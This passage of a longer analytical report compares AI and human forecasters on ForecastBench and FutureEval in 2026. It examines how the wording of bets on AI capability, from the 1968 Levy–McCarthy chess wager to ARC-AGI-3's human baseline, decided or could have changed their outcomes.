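The superforecasters' lead disappeared in the summer of 2026, about two years after models roughly matched the public. The table shows that result and the year's two other main comparisons, the Metaculus Cup and FutureEval, in which Metaculus compares bots with its professional forecasters.

| Human standard | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
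| Median forecast of the superforecasters | About level with the best AI system on ForecastBench in July |
| Entrants in the Metaculus Cup | AI first, second and fifth on 5 September |
| Team of ten Metaculus pros | Ahead of a team of ten bots by 1.25 points per question in spring and 0.26 in summer |
| Individual Metaculus pros | Nine of ten ahead of every bot in spring, four of ten in summer |

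The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tested whether its top systems were less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to show a difference, but a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, and 0.14 is stronger evidence of a human lead than 0.41 is. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute considers these questions closer to a test of judgement than its automatically generated ones about data such as stock prices.

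AI drew level with the superforecasters on ForecastBench earlier than almost anyone had predicted. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Those predictions now look late, although they were about beating the superforecasters rather than drawing level with them. The institute's own extrapolation was closer, pointing in the spring to parity in about November, according to Mentat's *The forecasting gap, in Brier points* (2026).

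The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and the Hindustan Times points out that its entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. Even within the Cup, a ranking depends heavily on who is counted. In fall 2025, a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 23rd out of 539, in the top 5%, but most of the people it beat had skipped many of the questions. Among the 42 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of them, it was also 23rd, just below the median.

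FutureEval is a stricter test because selected professionals answer the same questions as the bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results in September. The bots' average score against the pros was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935, so the pros' lead was well within what chance would produce.

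The FutureEval scores also show that a straight-line forecast can be badly wrong. In the four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, a trend that pointed to a widening gap with the pros, but their next score was −1.25. Metaculus didn't compare the bots with the pros between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, so these figures don't show whether the improvement was gradual or sudden.

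Combining forecasts helps both sides, so a bet has to specify whether it compares teams or individuals. Metaculus found that in spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the pros' team, considerably worse than the ten bots together. Adding weaker bots eventually lowered the bot team's score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. ForecastBench has a similar problem. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. Cassi's system reduces this mismatch because it combines several models.

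By summer 2026, the pros' team had lost most of its lead, about a year before Metaculus had expected AI to pass the pros. The two comparisons aren't quite the same, because Metaculus tracks progress with models that all get one standard prompt, while the best bots in the tournament have harnesses that search for news and combine models. Astral Codex Ten estimated that general models were about six months behind such specialised systems, so the choice of harness can move the date by about that much.

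AI's results on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to harder kinds. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that they still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and that they were working on a benchmark to test whether this was true.

### Human scores frozen in 2024

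ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and AI systems have been compared with those results since. Because the AI systems answer newer questions, the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the benchmark compares improving machines with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

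Good Judgment also argues that the snapshot doesn't show the superforecasters at their best. They worked largely alone, though earlier experiments found that teams do better than individuals, and they barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in very little time, and that developers now know what kinds of data questions to expect. A new test of superforecasters working in teams could well set a higher bar. By the formula, that would delay the date when AI passes it, though not by much if AI keeps improving at its recent rate.

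In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment pointed to FutureEval, which compares bots with up-to-date human forecasts and in which the pros still led "by a large margin". That argument no longer holds, because in results published since then the best bots nearly matched the pros. This makes the ForecastBench result more believable, although the pros aren't the same people as the superforecasters and FutureEval's questions resolve within months.

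Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found another problem for anyone who writes a superforecaster's score into a bet. ForecastBench now converts its results into an index on which higher is better. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts never changed. ForecastBench first compares each forecaster with the market price on each question. The superforecasters' average Brier score stayed 0.0173 lower than the market's, but the conversion to the index also uses the average difficulty of all the market questions, which rose as new ones were added.

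Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August, when it was ahead of the superforecasters, but it would have failed a bet that set the bar at 80.3 in April. The changing conversion affects both scores in the same way, so it didn't create Cassi's lead. The lead is tiny. Cassi's average Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better, so Cassi led by less than 0.005. Each of the two scores has a margin of error of nearly 0.02, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

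Both the people and the AI systems saw a market price before they answered. Someone who copied it would have scored 70.9, and Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries with enough data did significantly worse than that price. A market price is therefore a much higher bar than it may sound, and it stays up to date. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would at least replace the two-year-old scores.

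### When the wording changes the date

Surveys about advanced AI often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This bar is extremely high because a machine has to beat the people who now do each task, on both quality and price, from plumbing to pure mathematics. Epoch AI describes a survey of 421 people in which half expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Most had some experience in AI, but they weren't a random sample of the field, because the organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media.

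*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of occupations, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2116.

The researchers expected machines to be able to do all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116. That difference of 69 years can't come from a gap in capability. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a particular surgeon or teacher, and everything that would make that person hard to replace, while "every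 task" sounds like a statement about technology. A bettor who treats 2116 as the researchers' considered view should also explain why they gave 2047 for all tasks.

The two surveys defined high-level machine intelligence the same way, so the definition doesn't explain the 17 years between their dates. The second survey had different respondents, who answered later, after more progress. Forecasters can also disagree about either half of the formula. Someone with a late date may expect slow progress, or may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think that benchmarks are a long way from real work. In the survey described by Epoch AI, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher FrontierMath scores, so they disagreed with the others at least partly about the rate of progress.

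Respondents as a whole estimated that rate accurately over a one-year period. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But forecasters have tended to underestimate the rate of progress over longer periods and for larger breakthroughs. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did solve one. If forecasters underestimate the rate, they will overestimate how much time a higher bar adds.

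### Translating a probability from one bar to another

Suppose a forecaster gives a 65% chance that AI will match the typical expert at some task by the end of 2029, and wants to know the chance that it will match the best expert by then. If both bars use the same test, a machine that passes the higher one has also passed the lower one, so that chance can't be more than 65%. If the tests differ, that limit doesn't apply, and the forecaster should estimate the two chances separately.

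To estimate how much a higher bar delays the forecast date, a forecaster needs the gap between the bars and more than one guess at the rate of progress. Suppose the best expert is one point above the typical one, and machines are equally likely to gain one point a year or half a point. A machine would then match the best expert one year after matching the typical one if progress is fast, and two years after if it is slow. To match the best expert by the end of 2029, it would have to match the typical one by the end of 2028 in the fast case, or the end of 2027 in the slow case.

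| AI matches the typical expert by the end of | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 2028 | 70% | 25% | 47.5% |
| 2029 | 90% | 40% | 65% |

The table gives a 70% chance in the fast case and 10% in the slow case. Since the two are equally likely, the chance of matching the best expert by the end of 2029 is 40%. In general,

P(higher bar by date *T*) = Σ *w* × *F*(*T* − *g*/*r*)

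where *w* is the probability of each scenario, *g* is the gap, *r* is the rate of progress in that scenario, and *F* is the chance in that scenario of passing the lower bar by the date in brackets. A forecaster who is unsure about the gap can add scenarios with different values of *g*.

Fast progress both makes an early pass on the lower bar more likely and shortens the wait for the higher one. Simply moving the average column by the average delay of a year and a half does not account for this, and gives about 36%.

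If a machine has already passed the lower bar, the forecaster needs only the probability that it will reach the higher one in time. The best evidence is usually the machine's latest score, not the date it passed the lower bar, because the machine may since have risen far above that bar and come close to the higher one.

A bet resolves only when somebody shows that a machine has passed the test, which can be later than the date on which it first could. A test against ten ordinary professionals is easier to arrange than a match against the world champion, who may not agree to play. A higher bar can therefore delay resolution even when the machine is ready, and in a fast-moving field that delay may be longer than the time the machine takes to improve from the professionals' level to the champion's.

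## Writing the bar into a bet: wagers from chess to mathematics

Someone who is right about AI can still lose a bet if the bar measures the wrong thing. The six wagers below used very different bars, and in several a small change to the bar would have changed the winner. The table names the more sceptical side first.

| Bettors | Year | Stakes | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
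| David Levy and John McCarthy, later joined by other AI researchers | 1968 | £1,250 in total | The result of a chess match | Levy won in 1978 |
| Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | $20,000, for charity | Three judges chosen by a committee | Runs to the end of 2029 |
| Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2022 | Reputation | The two of them | AI reached the bar in 2025 |
| Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett | 2023 | $500 each | Caplan, with a right of appeal | Runs to January 2029 |
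| Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage | 2024 | $2,000 against $20,000, for charity | A panel that both accept | Runs to the end of 2027 |
| Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu | 2025 | $750 against $250 | Litt | Litt conceded in August 2026 |

### One named chess player

At a party in 1968, David Levy, who won the Scottish chess championship that year, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a game. McCarthy predicted that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy suggested a bet. Their host, Donald Michie, raised the stakes, and other AI researchers joined the bet later.

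The standard was a single person, Levy, whom a program had to beat in a match. He defeated four programs in 1977 and 1978. Shortly before the deadline, he played the last of them, Northwestern University's Chess 4.7, over six games. He won by 4½ points to 1½, but the program drew one game and won another after Levy tried a risky opening.

If winning a single game had been enough, Levy would have lost the bet. McCarthy's remark at the party could apply to either one game or a match. The program scored 25%, which is the expected score under the Elo formula for a player rated about 190 points below the opponent. Such a player still wins occasionally, so under a single-game rule the programmers could have kept trying until they got lucky.

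If the bar had been the average tournament player, McCarthy would have won by 1974, when an earlier version of the program had an American rating above the average player's. Levy would have been safe until 1997 if the program had needed to match the world champion.

Naming Levy also prevented an argument about what counts as an expert. In 1977 Chess 4.5, the predecessor of Levy's last opponent, won the Minnesota Open, a tournament for people. If the bet had required "expert level", McCarthy could have cited that result and Levy could have cited his own victories. A title with published requirements, such as grandmaster, would have been nearly as easy to check as a named player. But the bet would have had to require results that would earn a person the title, since chess officials might have refused to award it to a program.

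A named player's strength can change, however. Levy later offered $1,000 to the first program to beat him, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. Deep Thought won the money in 1989. Levy had written in 1973 that he would still win the original bet if it were extended by ten years, and Deep Thought beat him a year after that extension would have ended. But he had spent many years away from tournaments, so Deep Thought may have faced a weaker player than Chess 4.7 did. A fixed rating would be a more stable bar for a long bet.

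Levy's forecasts about higher bars were less accurate. Also in 1973, he speculated that no program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In 1996 he said he would stake his life on Garry Kasparov being able to beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later.

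### Three judges, three foils and a ranking

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bets that a computer will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bets that none will. As Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, explains, each trial has four candidates: one computer and three people, called foils, whom the judges don't know. Each of three judges interviews every candidate by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The judges then label each candidate human or machine and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

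- at least two of the three judges label it human;
- its median rank equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

Even a perfect imitator would often fail. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the people, so each ranks the four at random and labels the lowest one a machine. At least two judges would label the computer human 84% of the time, but it would pass the ranking test only 56% of the time. Without ties, it would need to finish in the top two of four, which has a 50% chance, and ties raise that chance slightly. In this example, a computer that fails the labelling test also fails the ranking test, so its chance of passing both is 56%.

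The rules also don't specify how many trials the computer has to pass in a test session, which has at least three. If the trials are independent, a perfect imitator has a 92% chance of passing at least one of three, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. Kurzweil can also call extra sessions before 2029 if he finds the money, and each would give a machine another chance. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third writes the detailed procedure. It should decide how many passes to require before anyone knows how a particular machine performs.

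Kurzweil might already have won if the test were shorter, since GPT-4.5 usually passed for the real person in the five-minute conversations mentioned earlier. In this bet, a judge has two hours to find a weak point.

As with the Loebner Prize, a machine can fail by being too capable. The human foils cannot have machine-enhanced intelligence, even through an external computer, so a candidate with superhuman knowledge would stand out. The rules allow every candidate to lie, so the machine may pretend not to know things. But then it has to predict what an ordinary person would get wrong, a skill with little use outside the test. Someone who wants to bet on ability should choose tasks on which a better answer never lowers the score.

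Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters about this wager in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### An olympiad gold medal

In 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, staked their reputations as forecasters on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky said it was at least 16%, and they treated his figure as exactly 16% for scoring.

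Christiano (2022) proposed in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* to score the result in bits, which measure how much more probability one forecaster gave to the outcome than the other did. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, and a reader who had trusted both men equally would then give his forecasts twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, and the same reader would give his forecasts about 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's. Christiano later added that readers could reasonably adjust by less, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

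Before the 2025 olympiad, Christiano explained in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* when he would concede. The AI had to exist before the exam, finish each day's problems within the contestants' four and a half hours, and solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit. It could draft many proofs but had to choose one to submit, so a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best.

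The rule limits how much one company can benefit from luck by trying repeatedly, but it doesn't adjust for several companies trying at once. If five companies each made one attempt with an independent 15% chance of success, at least one would succeed 56% of the time.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results, so Yudkowsky's forecast had been the better one. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI evaluated its own model without entering. Christiano had been willing to accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that both systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

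Requiring one more solved problem would have reversed the result. Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving an olympiad's hardest problem, normally number six, and both systems failed it, consistent with his low forecast. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for that bar. Several AI systems cleared it a year later with perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

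If the bar had been silver, the date it was met would have depended on the time limit. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard in 2024, but *AI achieves silver medal standard* reports that they took up to three days on some problems. Christiano had given bronze or silver about a 20% chance, so silver would have surprised him less.

A medal is easy to check, but the difficulty of winning one varies from year to year. Epoch AI uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated the five problems that the gold-medal systems solved in 2025 between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. Google's AlphaProof reached only silver in 2024, but it solved a problem rated 40, which was harder than any that the two gold-medal systems solved a year later.

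"The hardest problem" is no simpler as a bar, because a problem can be hard for people and easy for machines. One reader of Christiano's post cited a 2005 problem that a computer could prove in one line with the right tool, and expected AI to solve a "hardest problem" before it won gold. Another, who had served on the jury of a Romanian olympiad, thought gold was much more likely, since specialised programs could solve enough of the other problems in a lucky year. AI did win gold first, although with general language models rather than specialised programs.

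Christiano and Yudkowsky never fully agreed on the wording of their bet. Christiano required an AI built before the exam. Yudkowsky disliked an existing challenge's requirement that the AI's code be public before the exam, so he predicted only that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. Traders on Manifold argued over whether a new model that did well on the previous year's exam would count. The July results made the argument unnecessary, but a result in November could have left each man with a reasonable claim to have won. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a smaller wager on the same medal, in which the bettor and Michael Vassar dropped the requirement for public code, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to judge the outcome if they disagreed.

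### A professor's own exams

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Under the terms in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), Barnett chooses the AI, which takes each exam once. Caplan grades it on the same scale as his students, and an A− counts as an A.

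Three months later GPT-4 retook the exam and scored 73 out of 100, where an A began at 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admits to "no small dismay" and notes that the score would have been the fourth-highest in the class. He first suspected that the model had seen the exam in training, but friends assured him that it had no new training data. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model then got 74 points on another exam, where an A began at 50.

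The five-of-six rule sets a higher bar than a single A. If an AI gets an A on each exam with probability *q*, independently, it passes with probability 6*q*⁵(1 − *q*) + *q*⁶. Caplan had expected AI to get about half As and half Bs by 2029, which would have given Barnett only an 11% chance of winning. After GPT-4's first A, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10–15%. By the same formula, this implies he thought an AI had about a 90% chance of getting an A on any one exam.

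A higher bar, such as the top score in the class, would have protected Caplan for longer, because GPT-4 would have failed to meet it. By 2026, when models were solving research problems in mathematics, he looked likely to lose even with that bar. A market listed beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* had already put his chance of winning at 7% in February 2025.

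One reader of Bet On It, Caplan's blog, thought meeting the bar depended more on the test conditions than on intelligence. The reader argued that even Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, might miss an A− on five of the six exams because he wouldn't know what Caplan had emphasised in class. The reader wanted the AI to have past exams or lecture notes. The concern was reasonable, but GPT-4's marks don't support it. The model got full marks on both questions about what particular authors had argued. Its worst mark, three out of ten, was on a question about car mechanics' wages that needed only basic supply and demand.

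Caplan grades the exams that decide his own bet, which is a conflict of interest. Barnett graded the first exam separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and reached the same grade, so the conflict made no difference in that case. The terms let Barnett appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, but Tabarrok can only replace an exam with an older one, not change a grade. Grading the AI's exam among the students' papers, without names, would have been a simpler protection.

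The payout is also less clear than the bar. Barnett paid $500 in advance, and Caplan owes $500 if the AI succeeds. Under a literal reading, Barnett would then only get his own money back, which can't be what they meant. The terms should state the total each side ends up with. They cover other contingencies more thoroughly. If either man dies or becomes unable to comply, Caplan's heirs keep the $500, and if Tabarrok throws out more than four exams, Barnett gets a refund.

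### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, about what AI could do by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks at three levels. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same with a novel; write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
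| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet is worthwhile for him only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. Losing would cost either man less than it appears, because both have pledged to donate their stakes whatever happens, and the result only determines who chooses the charities.

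The first two levels contain six tasks, so to complete eight, AI needs at least two from the top level. Converting proofs is probably the easiest of those, but AI would still need to write a book or screenplay of prizewinning quality or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. The bet is therefore as hard as its eighth-easiest task. If the bar were seven, AI could pass without meeting the standard of any famous prize.

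Small risks of failure also add up. If AI has an independent 95% chance of doing each of the seven easiest tasks, it has only a 70% chance of doing all seven. If it failed one, it would have to do two of the three prize tasks to win.

Marcus and Brundage softened the proof task after Litt, the mathematician in the last of the six wagers, raised concerns. They had originally asked for "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. The revised test uses twenty papers whose background results are either already in computer-readable libraries or within a limited amount of extra reading. But AI has to get all twenty right, and it needs a success rate of nearly 97% per paper to have a 50% chance of doing so.

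A real Nobel Prize is easy to verify, but someone has to judge whether work is "Nobel-caliber." The prize itself wouldn't have suited this bet, because it goes to people, often decades after their work. Marcus and Brundage instead leave the decision to a panel that both accept, which can consult anyone and take months. The panel may also have to judge tasks that nobody has attempted with AI, because a task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

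A recent case in mathematics shows how hard the panel's job could be. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes how Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, working with Anthropic's model Claude. To count this as the Nobel-caliber discovery, the panel would have to treat mathematics as a science, though it has no Nobel Prize, and agree that Alpöge's part amounted to "little or no human involvement".

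In September 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". Marcus is a party to the bet, and his count looks too low for the proof task at least. A month earlier, OpenAI's model Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems and written each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Zvi). The proof task involves translating other people's published proofs instead, but that requires a similar ability. If Marcus wins, it will more likely be because AI fails the book and screenplay tasks.

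Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of AGI. One reader objected that the three prize tasks would show substantially more than AGI, since so few people could do them. The objection is fair, and the difficulty of those tasks favours Marcus. AI could write good legal briefs, reliable code and accurate obituaries, and take over much of the work in those fields, yet Brundage could still lose the bet because it couldn't write a great screenplay.

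### Conceding before the terms are met

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher and entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be producing top-level research papers by 2030. Litt gave three-to-one odds, so he needed to be at least 75% confident of winning for the bet to be worthwhile.

Published versions of the bar differ. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) requires number theory papers that meet the 2025 standard of *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and can use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. In a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt describes papers as good as the best few published in 2025, produced at a cost comparable to that of human experts. One trader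 estimated that *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year, so "the best few" is a higher bar than the average *Annals* paper.

The bettors also had to decide whether one paper was enough. Litt said the bet concerned a capability, so AI would have to produce such papers repeatedly, though an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would probably be enough by itself. Litt was both the sceptic and the judge, but he promised to favour Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

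In February 2026 Litt wrote that he expected to lose. He conceded in early August, and the immediate trigger was OpenAI's announcement of Astra's ten results. *Annals* had not yet accepted a paper by AI. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he acknowledges that the terms hadn't been met but expects them to be met "very soon".

Those results didn't clearly satisfy the terms. They were mostly in geometry, algebra, combinatorics and theoretical computer science, while the bet was about number theory. People had prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, so Astra hadn't produced the papers fully autonomously. The results clearly met only the cost limit of $100,000 per solution. Zvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices of an existing model, or $200 each. That leaves out the problems Astra tried and failed to solve,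 but at $200 per attempt it could have failed 499 times for every success and still stayed within the limit.

Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Litt's example of an obvious pass, could have been disputed. The result is of the greatest importance in number theory, but Alpöge had guided Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Litt would probably have paid anyway, because he had promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases.

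The same problem arose with a forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which gave AI a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science venue in 2026. By August AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that it could explain its work well enough to write such a paper. The blog's author called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". A bet on mathematical research should specify separately who must find the result, who must write it up and who may help.

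Litt would probably have lost the bet sooner with a lower bar, such as an ordinary publishable paper. If the bar had been to match top mathematicians across the whole subject, he would have had much less reason to concede in August. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but found this was "definitely not true", because models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

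Conceding this bet early was cheap. Someone with probability *p* of winning gives up an expected *p* × $1,000 by conceding, because a win would bring him $250 and save him from paying $750. If Litt had a 5% chance left, conceding cost him an expected $50. Barnett had also conceded early in a previous bet, in which he and Besiroglu were the sceptics. Caplan, who had a 10–15% chance of winning and already held Barnett's money, preferred to wait.

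An early concession settles who pays, but it is only evidence of what the person conceding now expects. Litt's concession does not prove that AI had written an *Annals*-quality paper by August 2026. It is still good evidence about the direction of the field, because Litt knows the subject and had a reason not to concede.

### A model clause

The terms of most of these bets could fit in a short paragraph like this one:

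> By [date], a single AI system must be able to beat [passing rule] of [number] people from [group] at [tasks]. The people and the system get the same [time, tools, information and attempts], except for [differences]. [Judge] decides without knowing who produced which work. If [judge] can't serve, [substitute] decides. If nobody has completed the test by [later date], [result].

The last sentence stops a side that expects to lose from winning by delaying the test. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules, for example, give Kapor the win if no machine has passed by the end of 2029, so Kurzweil has to make sure a test takes place.

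Elon Musk made the kind of claim that needs such a clause. In August 2026 he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars and got no reply. If Musk had accepted in those words, a single digital task that AI did badly would have been enough for Marcus to claim victory. Musk could have answered that the task didn't count or that AI was better at it than most people. A usable version might be:

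> By 31 December 2027, one AI system must exist that can beat the best of ten professionals on at least 18 of 20 tasks done entirely on a computer. An independent organiser draws 20 occupations at random from an official list and recruits people with at least five years' experience in each. Everyone gets the same brief, files, internet access, two working days and one attempt, but the professionals may not use AI. Three other members of the occupation judge the work by majority vote, without knowing who produced it, and a tie counts against the AI. The organiser replaces any judge who withdraws. If the organiser hasn't finished by 30 June 2028, both sides get their money back.

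The best of ten professionals is on average at the 91st percentile of the occupation, which is a defensible meaning of "superhuman" and doesn't require a world champion for every job. A system that could win 95% of such contests would pass about 92% of the time, and one that could win 80% would pass about 21% of the time. Marcus might object that "anything" shouldn't allow two failures, and Musk might object that one bad day shouldn't make a system fail if it is nearly always better. They would have to agree on the number of failures allowed before the organiser draws the occupations.

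The test would take up to 400 days of professional work. At TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour for experts, that is about $380,000 for eight-hour days, before paying the judges. That cost might be acceptable with a million dollars at stake, but for a $500 bet it makes more sense to use an existing exam, as Caplan and Barnett did.

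## When the bar changes after bets are placed: ARC-AGI-3

When people bet on a benchmark, someone else usually controls the bar. ARC Prize, a foundation started by the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, launched the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 and changed its human baseline on 14 April, after people had already bet on when AI would reach it.

### The games and the people who played them

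ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short video games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo and a click on any square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels of increasing difficulty, the first of which is a tutorial. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as symmetry, gravity and objects that pursue goals. ARC Prize published 25 games and keeps the other 110 private so that developers can't train models on them. It tests the leading models on 55 of the private games.

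To get a human baseline, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 people took part, though the technical report gives the number as 486. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each and a 30-minute limit.

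Two details of the study affect the baseline in opposite directions. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed from game to game with little effort, which makes the human results look better. But the bonus rewarded people for finishing a game however many moves it took, so they may have used more moves than they needed.

ARC Prize (2026) announced the benchmark with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure is a combined score. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people had finished every level, so by design people can solve all of them. But across the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, while two of 14 finished the hardest, and ARC Prize describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones.

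### The original bar

ARC Prize scores a machine by how many actions it needs to finish each level. Thinking is free, and only moves that affect the game count. At launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the baseline for a level was the second-lowest number of actions among the ten people tested. The score was

level score = (baseline actions ÷ machine's actions)²

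up to a maximum of 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise machines that find the answer by trying everything. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more, so the last of eight levels has eight times the weight of the first.

In an official test, the machine in the first example would score zero, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore 4%. Among the launch results, the revised technical report gives Claude Opus 4.6 the highest score, 0.50%. It would have scored 4% if it had finished every level as slowly as the rules allow, so inefficient play alone can't explain its score. It must have failed at least seven eighths of the levels by weight.

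By the percentile formula given earlier, the second-best of ten random people is on average at about the 82nd percentile, which is the bar for a single level. But to score 100%, a player had to match the second-best person on every level, and that could be a different person each time.

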